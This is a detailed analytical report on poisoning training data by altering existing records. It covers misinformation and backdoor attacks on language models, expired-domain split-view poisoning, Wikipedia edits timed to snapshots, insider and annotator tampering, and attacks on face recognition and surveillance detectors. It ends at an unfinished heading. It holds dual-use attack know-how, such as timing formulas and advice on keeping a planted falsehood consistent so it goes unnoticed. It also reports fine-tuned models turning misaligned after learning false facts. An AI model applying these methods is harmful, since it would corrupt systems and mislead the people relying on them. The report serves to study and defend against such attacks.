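Some of the most striking numbers about false information come from studies that added documents. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of a model's training tokens with medical misinformation. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, that meant replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with 2,000 complete false articles, or about 500 tokens per article. This report classes the study as an injection attack, although its description sounds like editing, because the researchers did not rewrite existing medical articles. The false articles displaced other material, so the total amount of text stayed the same.

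The researchers measured an increase in harmful medical statements, not the reversal of one chosen fact. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review that covers the experiment, reports a 4.8% increase for prompts designed to draw out such statements. Scores on standard language benchmarks did not change, so a developer who relied on them would not have noticed the problem. NYU Langone, the New York medical centre, calls the added risk of medical harm significant.

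The 0.001% is a share of all the training text, most of which has nothing to do with medicine. If 18,000 other articles covered the same subject as the 2,000 false ones, a tenth of the training articles on that subject would be false. The result is therefore compatible with the finding that models' outputs roughly follow the share of false statements about a fact in the training data.

General benchmarks can also mislead in the other direction, because a score may fall due to the extra training rather than the false facts. Tian and Rizoiu found that training a model on false capitals lowered its score on a broad test of knowledge by 4.39 percentage points. Training on the true capitals lowered it almost as much, and the 0.31-point difference was small enough to be due to chance.

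In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024) ran a small experiment that comes closer to an edit. They fine-tuned a medical model on responses rewritten to name an unsuitable drug, and the model then named such drugs much more often.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how firmly a model can hold a false fact. They used one model to write 40,000 documents consistent with a falsehood, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F when the usual temperature is 350°F. They then fine-tuned another, the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3, on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. The trained model used the false temperature in related tasks, such as writing software for an oven, and often defended it when another model argued against it. Training was less effective for falsehoods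 that contradict basic science. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text stating it.

The false answers typically began to appear after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about one to five million tokens. More plausible falsehoods needed fewer documents, and a smaller set repeated several times also worked for these. Documents were effective mainly because they stated the falsehood clearly and agreed with one another. Realistic style mattered much less, and it made no difference whether the documents included famous people and institutions, fictional ones or none. This fits the evidence for consistent errors, and it suggests that editing a prestigious source gives an attacker little advantage beyond the number of copies that reach the training set.

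An attacker might have to edit more or fewer existing documents than the figure of 2,000 to 10,000 suggests. The number could be higher because Slocum and colleagues wrote every document to support the falsehood, with background and consequences to match, whereas an edited article may contain one false sentence among many that contradict it. But they also left all the true statements from the model's original training untouched, and an editor would remove some of them before training began, which could make the number lower.

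Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) report a much smaller number in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They planted backdoors in language models by adding 250 documents, and this worked about equally well on models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. But a backdoor depends on a trigger, and if an attacker chooses one that hardly ever appears in ordinary text, clean documents won't teach the model a different response to it. By contrast, a dataset 20 times as large would probably state the capital of France about 20 times as often, so the number of edits needed to change that fact should grow with the dataset. The experiment did not test replacing a known fact or altering existing documents.

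### False facts and wider misbehaviour

An attack on a single fact can affect a model's behavior on other subjects. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowingly Wrong* that training a model on false but harmless-looking answers can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations, as training on risky financial advice does.

The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, on wrong answers to mathematics problems, sorted into five levels of wrongness. If the correct answer was 108, a solution at the lowest level might give 110 and one at the highest level 240. They then asked the model unrelated questions and counted misaligned answers, meaning answers that reveal harmful aims or attitudes. The share of misaligned answers rose from 4% after training on the mildest errors to over 60% after training on the worst, while the model kept most of its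 general ability. Wrong answers about trivia, cooking and sports produced the same pattern.

A further test changed one fact at a time, which is closer to what an editor would do. The researchers chose 12 recent events and wrote a true and a false dataset for each, identical except for the claim. Models trained on the true versions misbehaved no more than before, but those trained on the false versions generally misbehaved more. The increase was largest where the model's internal activity still marked the true fact as true after training, even though the model now stated the false one. Across the 12 facts, the correlation between the increase in misbehavior and the degree to which internal activity still marked the true fact as true was 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another.

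The way the false answers were generated also mattered. In the original false dataset, the model had followed an instruction to assert each false event. The researchers produced a second false dataset for each event by having a model answer from within a coherent story in which the event had happened. They deleted the instruction and the story before fine-tuning, so only the questions and answers remained. The answers that came from the story caused less misbehaviour for 11 of the 12 facts, and in most cases the model's internal activity then marked the false event as true.

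Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think the conflict between what the model states and what it still represents as true causes the misbehaviour. The correlation supports this but does not prove it, and one of the 12 facts, about Pluto, did not fit. If they are right, an attacker who wants to plant one falsehood unnoticed has a reason to make it consistent with the surrounding records, because a falsehood that conflicts with the model's other knowledge may cause strange behaviour elsewhere that exposes it. An attacker who wants general damage could do the opposite, using records that look harmless. A safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of the records in any of the false datasets, and a language model that rated their harmfulness flagged at most 1.2%. Both flagged 76–99% of openly harmful medical and financial advice.

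In these tests, every record in a small fine-tuning set taught the same falsehood or the same kind of error. It is unknown whether a few altered documents in a large pretraining set could cause any wider misbehaviour.

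## Who can alter records that are already in a training set

In nearly all experiments so far, researchers edited their own copies of the data. A real attacker has to reach the data before someone else trains on it. A photograph might pass from a web page to the person who compiles the dataset, then to annotators who label it, a server that stores it and a developer who downloads it. At each step, someone copies the photograph or records where to find the original. An edit affects only the copies that people make afterwards.

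### Staff, annotators and account holders

Employees and contractors who can write to the stored dataset have the widest reach, because they can change the content or label of any record until training begins. They can also see the whole dataset and often the trained model, so they could use influence functions to look for critical records, which most outsiders could not do. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a report for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), Hershkovitz (2026) also counts intruders in an organisation's systems as insiders. Hershkovitz writes that aggrieved staff tend to cause conspicuous damage, while people recruited by a state, a rival firm or a criminal group tend to plant subtle errors that last.

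Anyone who can edit the scripts that clean and convert data can also alter records. A script that resizes photographs could also swap the labels of selected stop signs, and a check of the original files would not reveal the change.

Annotators can affect only the records in their own batches, usually only the labels, and only while the labelling is under way. A false label is strictly an edit only if the record already had a label, as when a developer sends an existing dataset out for correction.

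Labelling services often collect several answers for each item and keep the most common one. If 5% of the workers were colluding and the service assigned three workers at random to each of the 1,000 road signs, the colluders would have a majority on only about seven. But Hershkovitz notes that malicious workers may be able to choose which items they label, and a small group could then pick the same signs and outvote the other workers on them.

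Hershkovitz cites a survey in which 25–35% of responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, looked suspicious or unreliable. He infers that 3–5% of annotators could significantly alter a model's behaviour if they coordinated. The survey is weak evidence for that figure, because the careless and insincere answers it measured would largely cancel out, as random label flips do.

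Many developers download datasets that someone else has prepared. Hugging Face, the best-known hosting service, has more than 100,000 public datasets, according to Fendley and colleagues. Anyone with the password or access key for the account that holds a dataset can change any record in that dataset, and the change reaches everyone who then downloads the current version. Developers who already have a copy are unaffected until they update it. A compromised data broker could likewise send the same altered records to many customers.

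### Pages that a dataset only links to

Some image datasets store web addresses instead of the images themselves. LAION-400M, which developers use to train models on pictures and text together, lists about 400 million addresses with a caption for each. Users must download the images themselves, perhaps years after the compilers did, and whoever controls an address by then can change the image they get. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call this split-view poisoning, because the compiler and the later user see different content at the same address.

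The easiest way to gain control of an address is to buy an expired domain name. The new owner can put any picture there but cannot change the caption, which is part of the list, so this is a content edit with a fixed label. The attacker does not need to know when someone will download the dataset, as long as they keep the domain until then.

Carlini and colleagues checked which domains had expired and what they would cost. The last column gives minimum figures for 2022–23.

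| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Available for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces) | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub (faces) | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 million | 0.24% | 0.02% |

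Older lists tend to have more dead links, but an attacker can buy control of far more images in a large list for the same money. With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled about 200,000 images in LAION-400M, compared with about 600 in FaceScrub. Controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, or some 40,000 images, would have cost $60 a year. Even a new list can be vulnerable, as COYO-700M had expired domains on the day it came out because collecting it had taken nearly a year.

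This attack works only on people who download the images after the attacker buys the domain. To count such downloads, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests, without returning any images. They recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. PubFig was 12 years old when they began, and people were still downloading it at least 15 times a month.

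They also tested how such an attack would affect a model, using a private copy of LAION-400M. They looked for images whose captions mentioned a chosen object and whose domains could be bought for no more than $1,000 in total. They then replaced 1,000 of those images, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The attack made the trained model give a particular picture the chosen wrong label 60% of the time. A similar attack made an image filter classify a particular picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time. The experiment modified existing records in a dataset of realistic size, but they describe only one training run.

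After hearing from Carlini and colleagues, the maintainers of six datasets, including CC-3M and LAION-400M, made the attack harder by publishing a hash for each image, a short code that no longer matches if the file changes. The researchers also added an optional hash check to the most popular download tool. But three datasets released after the first version of their paper, including Falcon RefinedWeb, came without hashes.

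LAION (2024), the organisation behind several of these lists, reissued its largest one as Re-LAION-5B to remove links to suspected images of child abuse, not to prevent poisoning. According to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*, LAION's lists contain a hash of each image file as well as its address. Checking the hash protects downloaders against altered images, but the 2023 estimates may still hold for anyone who skips that check.

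Owners of ordinary web pages can alter text in a similar way, but their opportunity is narrower. Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, stores the pages themselves, so an owner has to make the change before the crawler's next visit.

### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

Wikipedia is an attractive target because many language models train on it. It supplied over 75% of the words in the training set of BERT, an early language model, and 1.5% of the Pile, a much broader collection. Anyone can edit it, though volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes. But developers train on downloaded snapshots of the site, which the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, produces at regular intervals. A false statement that is on a page when the snapshot reaches it stays in that snapshot, even if a volunteer deletes it from the site a minute later.

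Carlini and colleagues call an edit timed in this way frontrunning. In 2022, English Wikipedia took snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month. Each one took nearly a day, and several programs worked through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. If t₀ is the time a snapshot starts and tᵢ the time it reaches article i, then

tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev),

where "prev" marks the times from the previous snapshot. If the last snapshot reached an article six hours after it started, the next one probably will too. The foundation published the starting times as they happened. It did not publish the time for each article, but Carlini and colleagues could work it out roughly from which edits had made it into the snapshot. Their predictions were usually accurate to within an hour.

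An attacker needs to edit an article shortly before it is copied into the snapshot, so that volunteers have little time to undo the change. In 18 months of Wikipedia's edit history, about 32% of the edits that were undone lasted more than an hour. Carlini and colleagues combined these delays with their predictions of when each article would be copied, and estimated that an attacker could get a false edit into the snapshot for at least 6.5% of articles. This figure is well below 32% because they counted an edit as too late if it might have missed the snapshot, and assumed that volunteers had until the latest possible moment to undo it.

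The 6.5% estimate assumes one attempt per article. Nobody could edit that many articles without hitting rate limits and bans, but someone interested in a single article could try repeatedly. Carlini and colleagues made the same calculation for 35 other languages and found 22 of them easier to attack than English, with estimates ranging from 0.95% to 25.3%. Smaller Wikipedias have shorter and more predictable snapshots. The researchers calculated all of these figures from public records and made no edits themselves.

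The Wikimedia Foundation has since changed its procedure. According to its *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), it dropped the mid-month snapshot in January 2026 and began publishing a new set of files, which it recommends as more stable. The document does not mention poisoning. The foundation's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* explains that the new files come from a stored table of page content. The 6.5% estimate does not apply to them, because the chance of capturing a false edit now depends on how quickly edits and corrections reach that table. But in early 2026 the foundation had no plans to withdraw the older file of current article text, so the original method may still work against developers who use it.

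Some false edits last so long that they don't need precise timing. In July 2026, the Wikipedia article on a World Cup referee wrongly identified him as Jewish for up to eight hours, according to news reports cited by The Signpost (2026), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's editors. The Signpost does not connect the edit to any snapshot or model.

### The animal-welfare edits

An edit that nobody reverts does not need to be timed. The Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a volunteer group, add sourced passages on animal welfare to articles about companies, politicians and other subjects. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) examined 125 of the group's edits on 115 pages and concluded that they measurably shape how language models handle the topic. The edits were factual and followed Wikipedia's rules, so they were not a modification attack, but a dishonest editor could use the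 same method.

The first of Brazilek and colleagues' two attribution methods, TrackStar, scores a passage higher when its gradient points in a similar direction to the question's. They took 36 of the volunteers' sections, paired each with another section from the same article, and scored them all with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For 80 questions about animal welfare, the volunteers' sections filled 68.0% of the top five places. For 90 questions about other matters, such as how many stores a company had, they filled 51.7%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

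Any text about animal welfare would probably score well on questions about animal welfare. The scores do not show that the volunteers' passages were in Llama's original training data or changed any of its answers.

The second method, MAGIC, works backwards through a training run to estimate how the loss on a question would change if one document were missing. The researchers fine-tuned a 1-billion-weight Llama model on 118 of the volunteers' sections and 118 random passages from Wikipedia, five times, with the documents in a different order each time. In every run, the volunteers had written all ten of the documents with the most influence on the animal-welfare questions, and four to six of the top ten for the other questions. Brazilek and colleagues report no effect on those other questions, but the volunteers' sections had slightly more influence on them than the random passages did, and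 the difference was statistically significant in four of the five runs.

The most influential sections tended to name specific commitments, organisations and years, such as a restaurant's promise to stop using eggs from caged hens and a campaign group's complaint about its slow progress. Ratings and brief statements of a politician's views were less influential. This suggests that some edits in a single campaign matter much more than others.

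In the fine-tuning test, Brazilek and colleagues trained one copy of the smaller model on the volunteers' sections and another on the random passages. They then measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. On the volunteers' text, perplexity was 11.9 before fine-tuning, 8.4 for the copy trained on that text and 12.4 for the other copy. The paper's abstract reports the gap between the two copies as a 32% improvement on "held-out" text. But the researchers describe no held-out text, and they seem to have tested each copy on the passages it had trained on. Models nearly always get better at predicting text they have just seen. Perplexity on the random passages also fell, from 15.5 to 11.4, for the copy trained on them.

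Researchers could measure the effect of the edits themselves by training one model on the old versions of the articles and another on the new ones, much as Tian and Rizoiu did with true and false capitals. Brazilek and colleagues did not use the old versions in their MAGIC and fine-tuning tests because the overlap in names and topics would have weakened the contrast. They acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the volunteers' wording from that of the topic, and that they did not measure a chatbot's responses in conversation.

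They nevertheless argue that the edits have already shaped much larger models, including GPT-4 and Claude. They estimate that the effect there would be only two to five times weaker than in their experiments, because developers give Wikipedia extra weight and train on it more than once. To reach this estimate, they compare the 15 trillion tokens in a large model's training data with about one trillion for the small model. But they measured the effect in a fine-tuning set of 236 documents, half of which were the volunteers' sections. English Wikipedia alone has about seven million articles, so the dilution in a full training set would be far greater than they calculate.

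The researchers also point out that news reports, trade publications and campaign groups publish many of the same facts, which would reinforce the edits. But a model could then learn those facts without the edits. For someone worried about tampering, the more useful finding is that the edits survived Wikipedia's normal review, so they will be in every new snapshot until someone removes them. The researchers disclose ties to animal-welfare organisations, and Gnauck belongs to the volunteer group.

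### Documented cases

There is little evidence of real attacks on existing training records. In a talk about the paper *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, Carlini (2023) said there were "almost no 'real' attacks" on machine-learning systems despite some 6,000 research papers on the subject. For the paper, Carlini and colleagues searched two datasets for domains that had changed hands and now returned different images. In CC-3M, they found one whose new owner was responding to image requests with an advertisement, and in LAION-400M they found none. However, they could examine only a sample of the LAION-400M domains involved, because about 175 million of the dataset's images had changed within five months of its release.

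Hershkovitz is more alarmed, calling data poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" and describing four real-world cases. None is a confirmed case of someone corrupting a deployed model by altering existing training records. One is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter in 2016 and began to produce offensive messages after users sent it theirs. The users were adding new material, not changing existing records. Another is a 2018 laboratory study in which researchers used specially made training records to corrupt a model that calculated doses of warfarin, a blood thinner.

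A third case is the work of Carlini and colleagues, who did not poison any public dataset. Hershkovitz nevertheless writes that such attacks result in "measurable contamination of major training corpora" and can affect 6–7% of Wikipedia's tokens. The original figure was an estimate of the share of articles, not tokens, that an attacker could reach. Hershkovitz also reports that criminal groups now sell data poisoning as a service, but does not name any dataset these groups have altered.

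The remaining case, the Pravda network, comes closest to a deliberate edit of existing training data. This Russian-linked operation runs more than 180 fake news sites. The sites are new material, but investigators also found more than 1,900 links to them in 44 language editions of Wikipedia, including 922 in Russian and 580 in Ukrainian. According to Hershkovitz, the campaign also changed existing articles, for instance by describing the 2022 invasion of Ukraine as an "internal conflict" and adding misleading claims to biographies of officials. If those changes were still in place when a snapshot captured the articles, the data that developers train on contains deliberate content edits.

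The effect of these edits on models is unproven. Hershkovitz says the operation has poisoned the training data of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, and that none of them gave a warning when asked about the network's content. But a chatbot that repeats a false claim may have found it in a web search, or learned it from the fake sites rather than from an edited article.

The lack of confirmed cases is more informative about some routes than others. Anyone can look up who owns a domain or read an article's edit history, but an outsider usually can't tell whether an employee has changed records in a private dataset.

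## Automated surveillance systems

An automated surveillance system uses machine-learning models to interpret camera footage so that people don't have to watch all of it. *The Security of IP-based Video Surveillance Systems* (Kalbo, Mirsky and colleagues, 2019) lists purposes such as sending police to an incident, tracking down a person afterwards and producing evidence. The system usually combines several models, each trained on a different kind of record. Depending on which records an attacker can alter, the system is likely to miss an event, match a face to the wrong person or raise a false alarm.

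### What each part learns from

An object detector finds people, vehicles and other objects in a picture. Annotators draw a box around each object in its training records and label it. As Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues explain in *AutoDetect* (2025), a detector must locate and classify objects, so an attacker can target either task. If someone deletes the boxes around people in dark clothing, the detector may learn to treat such people as background. Boxes drawn around empty pavement could teach it to report people who are not there. A tracker, which follows one person from frame to frame, often starts from the detector's boxes and would lose anyone the detector misses.

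A face recognition network learns from photographs labelled with names. It converts each face into a list of features, and training makes these features more similar for photographs of the same person and less similar for photographs of different people. If an attacker puts two people's photographs under one name, the network may learn to give them similar features and falsely match them. Splitting one person's photographs between two names could make the system fail to match two pictures of that person.

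Anomaly detectors look for unusual events, such as a burglary or a fight. Many of them train only on footage that the operator treats as normal. Mumcu, Doshi and Yilmaz (2022), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks Against Video Anomaly Detection Systems*, describe two common designs, which either predict the next frame or reconstruct the current one. Both raise an alarm when the result differs too much from the real frame. A usual measure of the difference is

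PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1/MSE),

where MSE is the mean squared error over all pixels, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. An error of 0.001 gives a PSNR of 30, and an error of 0.01 gives 20. If the alarm sounds below 25, only the frame with the larger error sets it off.

If an attacker replaces some of the normal training footage with scenes of people climbing a fence, the model may learn to predict climbing well, and a real climber would no longer push the PSNR below 25. If the attacker instead replaces every scene that contains a cyclist, the model never learns to predict cyclists and may raise an alarm for each one. Other anomaly detectors train on clips labelled "normal" or "anomalous", and an attacker could simply change those labels.

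Mumcu and colleagues caused the same two errors without altering any training data, by disrupting the wireless link between a camera and the detector. Slow or jerky video set off false alarms, and a frozen picture hid an anomaly by keeping the PSNR steady. These errors stop once the connection recovers, unlike those a model learns from altered records.

### The gallery and the training set

Most modern face recognition systems do not need to train on the people they look for. The operator takes a finished network and builds a gallery, a stored set of known faces. Evtimov, Sturmfels and Kohno (2020), in *FoggySight*, describe how a commercial search service can work. The company collects named photographs from social media and computes the features of each one. When a customer submits a picture of a stranger, the service returns the names attached to the most similar photographs. If g(a) is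 the list of features for photograph a, the distance between two photographs is

D(a, b) = ‖ g(a)/‖g(a)‖ − g(b)/‖g(b)‖ ‖².

Real networks use hundreds of features, but this example uses two. A camera photographs Alice, and the picture has the features (0.8, 0.6). In the gallery, Alice's photograph has the features (0.6, 0.8) and Bob's has (1, 0). The squared distances are 0.08 and 0.40, so the system returns Alice. If someone swaps the two names in the gallery, the same search returns Bob. If someone instead replaces Alice's photograph with a picture whose features are (−0.6, 0.8), its squared distance is 2.00 and Bob's photograph becomes the nearest. The system then wrongly returns Bob, or returns nobody if it accepts only squared distances below, say, 0.3.

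None of these changes affects the network's weights. They take effect at the next search, and restoring the entry undoes them, as with the rewritten passages that a chatbot looks up. Someone who can edit the gallery can therefore hide or frame a person much more easily than by corrupting the network. A gallery is training data only if the operator fine-tunes the network on it or uses an older kind of system that trains a classifier to choose among a fixed list of people.

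### Backdoors in face recognition

The best-known early attack on face recognition added records to the classifier's training set. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) used about 600,000 pictures of 1,283 people, taken from YouTube videos. They assumed that the attacker knew neither the model nor the existing data but could slip a few pictures into the training set, as an insider might.

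In the simplest version of the attack, researchers took one photograph of a person, made five slightly noisy copies and labelled them with someone else's name. The trained model then identified that photograph, and new noisy copies of it, as the other person every time in ten repetitions. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%, compared with 97.83% for a model trained on clean data.

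A second version let anyone impersonate the target by wearing a particular pair of glasses. Chen and colleagues pasted the glasses onto photographs of various people and added these to the training data under the target's name. With 57 such pictures, around 90% of faces with the glasses pasted on passed as the target, and different glasses never worked. When they made the glasses in the training pictures too faint to notice, success depended on the style. With 57 pictures, purple sunglasses still worked more than 90% of the time, but a large black frame worked only 7.25% of the time.

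In one of the few tests to use a physical object as the trigger, Chen and colleagues also photographed five friends wearing real glasses from five angles. The training set never included the friend being tested. With 40 added pictures, 20 of them real photographs of the other four friends, the sunglasses worked from every angle for two of the five people. For the other three, the success rate stayed below 100% even with 200 added pictures.

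The dataset held 600,000 pictures, but the average person in it had fewer than 470, so the 57 added pictures could make up a tenth or more of those under the target's name. The training procedure also drew the same number of pictures for each name in every pass, so the dataset's overall size offered little protection.

Chen and colleagues' attack did not alter existing training photographs, although Evtimov and colleagues describe it as modifying them. An insider could produce similar records by pasting glasses onto existing photographs and changing the names attached to them, much as Khan and Abusaqer did with white squares and digits, but Chen and colleagues did not test this. Their result also does not apply directly to a system with a gallery, because the person an attacker wants to impersonate may not appear in the network's training data.

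### Photographs altered before collection

People can use Fawkes and LowKey to alter their photographs before posting them. The tools make small pixel changes that shift a photograph's features, as measured by one or more known networks, away from the person's real ones. They rely on other networks reacting in the same way. A company that later collects the photograph would associate the person's name with the wrong features and so fail to recognise them in an unaltered picture from a security camera. Fawkes was promoted as offering "strong protection" against unauthorised models, and it had been downloaded 500,000 times by April 2021.

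*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) tested both tools on more than 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. In each trial, one celebrity altered every photograph that a company could collect, and the system then had to recognise that person in unaltered photographs. The researchers averaged the results over 20 celebrities. Their main test used a fixed network to find the nearest match in a gallery. The altered photographs were part of that gallery, but no model was trained on them.

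The tools worked fairly well against one older network. The system failed to identify protected people 55–77% of the time, compared with 8% for everyone else. But Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found two ways to defeat the protection.

A company can defend against a particular tool. Both tools were public, so the researchers ran them on photographs of half the celebrities and fine-tuned the network to give altered and unaltered pictures of the same person similar features. The error rate for protected people then fell to that of an average user. The researchers also trained a detector that recognised altered photographs with 99.8% precision and recall. A company could use such a detector to discard altered photographs, or the police could use it to investigate the people who posted them.

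A company can instead wait for a better network. The first version of Fawkes, from July 2020, substantially raised the error rate of only the network its designers had used to build it. An update in April 2021 worked on several more but failed against MagFace, a network published the month before. LowKey, from January 2021, misled MagFace but failed against a version of CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI, that the researchers had fine-tuned on faces.

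They argue that once a company has collected an altered photograph, the photograph's owner cannot change it again, but the company can apply any later network to it. The alteration would therefore have to mislead every future network for as long as the face stays recognisable, which could be ten years or more. Improving the tool does not protect photographs already collected. A network that the new version of Fawkes had fooled completely made errors only 6% of the time when half of a person's photographs were altered with the old version and half with the new one.

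Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that no strategy of this kind can protect users, but their experiments cannot prove a claim that strong. They tested two tools over a short period, on neatly cropped pictures, with only one protected person at a time. The conclusion also depends on future networks resisting old alterations, and their CLIP model could be misled by alterations designed for it. Someone who needs to stay unrecognised for a month might still benefit from a tool that fools the networks in use that month. However, users cannot check whether a tool does so, because they cannot see which network a company runs. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also worry that people who trust the tool might post pictures they would otherwise have kept offline.

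A single unaltered photograph in the gallery greatly reduced the protection, and many people had pictures online long before these tools existed. Evtimov and colleagues designed FoggySight for these people. Other users alter photographs of themselves to resemble the protected person's features, then post them as decoys. These are added to the gallery so that a search for the protected person returns the wrong names. When the helpers knew the recognition network, they needed two to four decoys for each unaltered photograph. Without that knowledge they needed more decoys and larger changes, but could still reduce correct identifications by a commercial service to under 10%. Like other photographs, decoys can't be changed once a company has collected them, and a company could avoid them by using only pictures from before such tools appeared.

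The networks in these tests date from 2021 or earlier, so the results cannot show how well photographs altered then would work against the systems of 2026. Since then, researchers have also used methods for disguising faces to attack training data. Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025), in *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, attacked anti-spoofing models, which check whether a camera is looking at a live person or a photograph of one. They took a picture of a face on a screen and hid its features in photographs of live people, which looked almost unchanged. They then replaced existing training photographs with these versions and kept the label "live", which makes this a clean-label edit.

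The attack required replacing a very large share of the live photographs. With half of them replaced, one model accepted the chosen fake as live every time, but its average error on the normal task rose from 12.68% to 19.06%. Another model also accepted it every time with 60% replaced, and its average error fell slightly. On a second dataset, the attack succeeded only 43% of the time with 80% replaced. An attacker able to replace that many photographs would probably have easier ways to get past the camera.

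### Crimes relabelled as normal

*STAIN-FL* (Kaur, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) tested darkness as a trigger in surveillance video, so an intruder would need no special glasses or sticker. The test used 1,900 real surveillance videos, half of them normal and half showing incidents such as assaults and robberies. It simulated four agencies training a shared anomaly detector through federated learning, in which each agency trains the model on its own videos and sends only the resulting weight changes, not the footage, to a server that combines them.

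The one malicious agency held 38% of the agencies' videos and changed the labels of its low-light incidents from "anomalous" to "normal". Besides editing these existing records, it manipulated the weight changes it sent to the server. It kept only the changes to weights that the other agencies rarely altered and multiplied them by 1.5. The experiment does not show how much effect the relabelling would have had alone.

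When the malicious agency attacked in only some rounds of training, the shared model missed up to 56.7% of dark incidents, while its overall accuracy fell by 1.66 percentage points. Attacking in every round raised the peak miss rate to 77.1%, but overall accuracy fell by 7.51 points, which the other agencies would be more likely to notice. These figures are for the standard way of combining the agencies' changes. A variant that limits how much each agency can change the model gave slightly lower peaks.

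The effect faded after the attack stopped but did not disappear. After the occasional attacks, the model missed at least half of the dark incidents in only two or three of the roughly 900 later rounds, and at least a quarter of them in an average of 336 rounds. Part of this lingering effect may be ordinary error, because dark footage is hard to interpret even without an attack, and Kaur and colleagues do not subtract the incidents that an unattacked model would have missed.

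Person tracking has received less attention. *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* (2025) groups earlier backdoor attacks on video models into classification, object detection and generation. None of these studies tests whether altered training records make a system lose a person or confuse two people as they move between cameras.

### Military vehicles with altered boxes and labels

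Object detectors have received more attention, and some of the work concerns military use. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes attacks that make a detector miss objects when a trigger is present. *Event Burst Trigger* (2026) describes an attack meant to cause false alarms instead. The attack edits randomly chosen existing training samples, adding a trigger and boxes around nonexistent objects while keeping all the correct boxes. The detector is meant to work normally until the trigger appears, then report many objects that aren't there.

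Liezenga and colleagues, at the Dutch research organisation TNO, tested how well this kind of attack works on military vehicle detection. They collected 1,456 public pictures with boxes around civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They then blended a small coloured patch into a share of the existing training pictures and changed the labels in those pictures to "military truck", without changing the size of the dataset. They wanted the detector to label any vehicle a military truck when the patch was in view.

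They fine-tuned two versions of YOLO, a widely used detector, with nine patch sizes. The table gives the range across those sizes. The F1 score, out of 100, measures performance on unaltered pictures.

| Detector and share of pictures altered | Patched pictures misclassified as intended | F1 on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, none | – | 94.2 |
| YOLOv3, 30% | 17.3–28.9% | 77.4–86.0 |
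| YOLOv3, 40% | 35.0–52.2% | 62.0–75.1 |
| YOLOv10, none | – | 94.9 |
| YOLOv10, 20% | 5.2–10.0% | 87.9–92.2 |
| YOLOv10, 30% | 17.3–39.4% | 79.9–86.1 |
| YOLOv10, 40% | 37.1–49.5% | 64.6–76.7 |

The attack worked on about half of the patched pictures at best, and by then the detector performed so poorly that a developer would surely notice. The patch may also have contributed little. The detectors often misclassified unpatched pictures as military trucks at a similar or higher rate, and Liezenga and colleagues suspect that the wrong labels caused most of the errors. If so, the experiment mainly shows what happens when a third of the labels are wrong. The success rate also varied with patch size in no clear pattern, so an attacker would need to run repeated trials on a similar system.

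The dataset was small, the vehicles filled much of each picture, and the photographs were taken from the ground, whereas military reconnaissance photographs are often taken from the air. The researchers also added the patches digitally, so the test does not show whether a patch painted on a real vehicle would work. They warn that attacks on image classifiers need far fewer altered records, and that the danger would grow if someone adapted those methods to detectors.

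The same study introduced AutoDetect, which searches training pictures for patches. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then tries to reconstruct it. The researchers trained this network on ordinary photographs, so it reconstructs unusual patterns badly. AutoDetect measures the reconstruction error in every small square of a picture and flags the picture if its largest error is unusually high compared with the largest errors in a set of clean pictures. For the military vehicles, a set of 99 clean pictures was sufficient, and a person could check that many by hand.

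In tests by Liezenga and colleagues, AutoDetect scored a randomly chosen patched picture higher than a randomly chosen clean one 94.1% of the time for the military vehicles and 96.5–97.0% of the time for two collections of everyday photographs. The patches in these tests were 25 pixels wide. With the same settings, AutoDetect did hardly better than guessing on everyday photographs with patches 10 or 15 pixels wide. The researchers doubt that such small patches can corrupt a detector, but when they altered 30% of the pictures, their own attack on YOLOv10 succeeded most often with a 10-pixel patch. AutoDetect also cannot find a wrong label in a picture that has no patch.

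### Conti's case for corrupting an adversary's data

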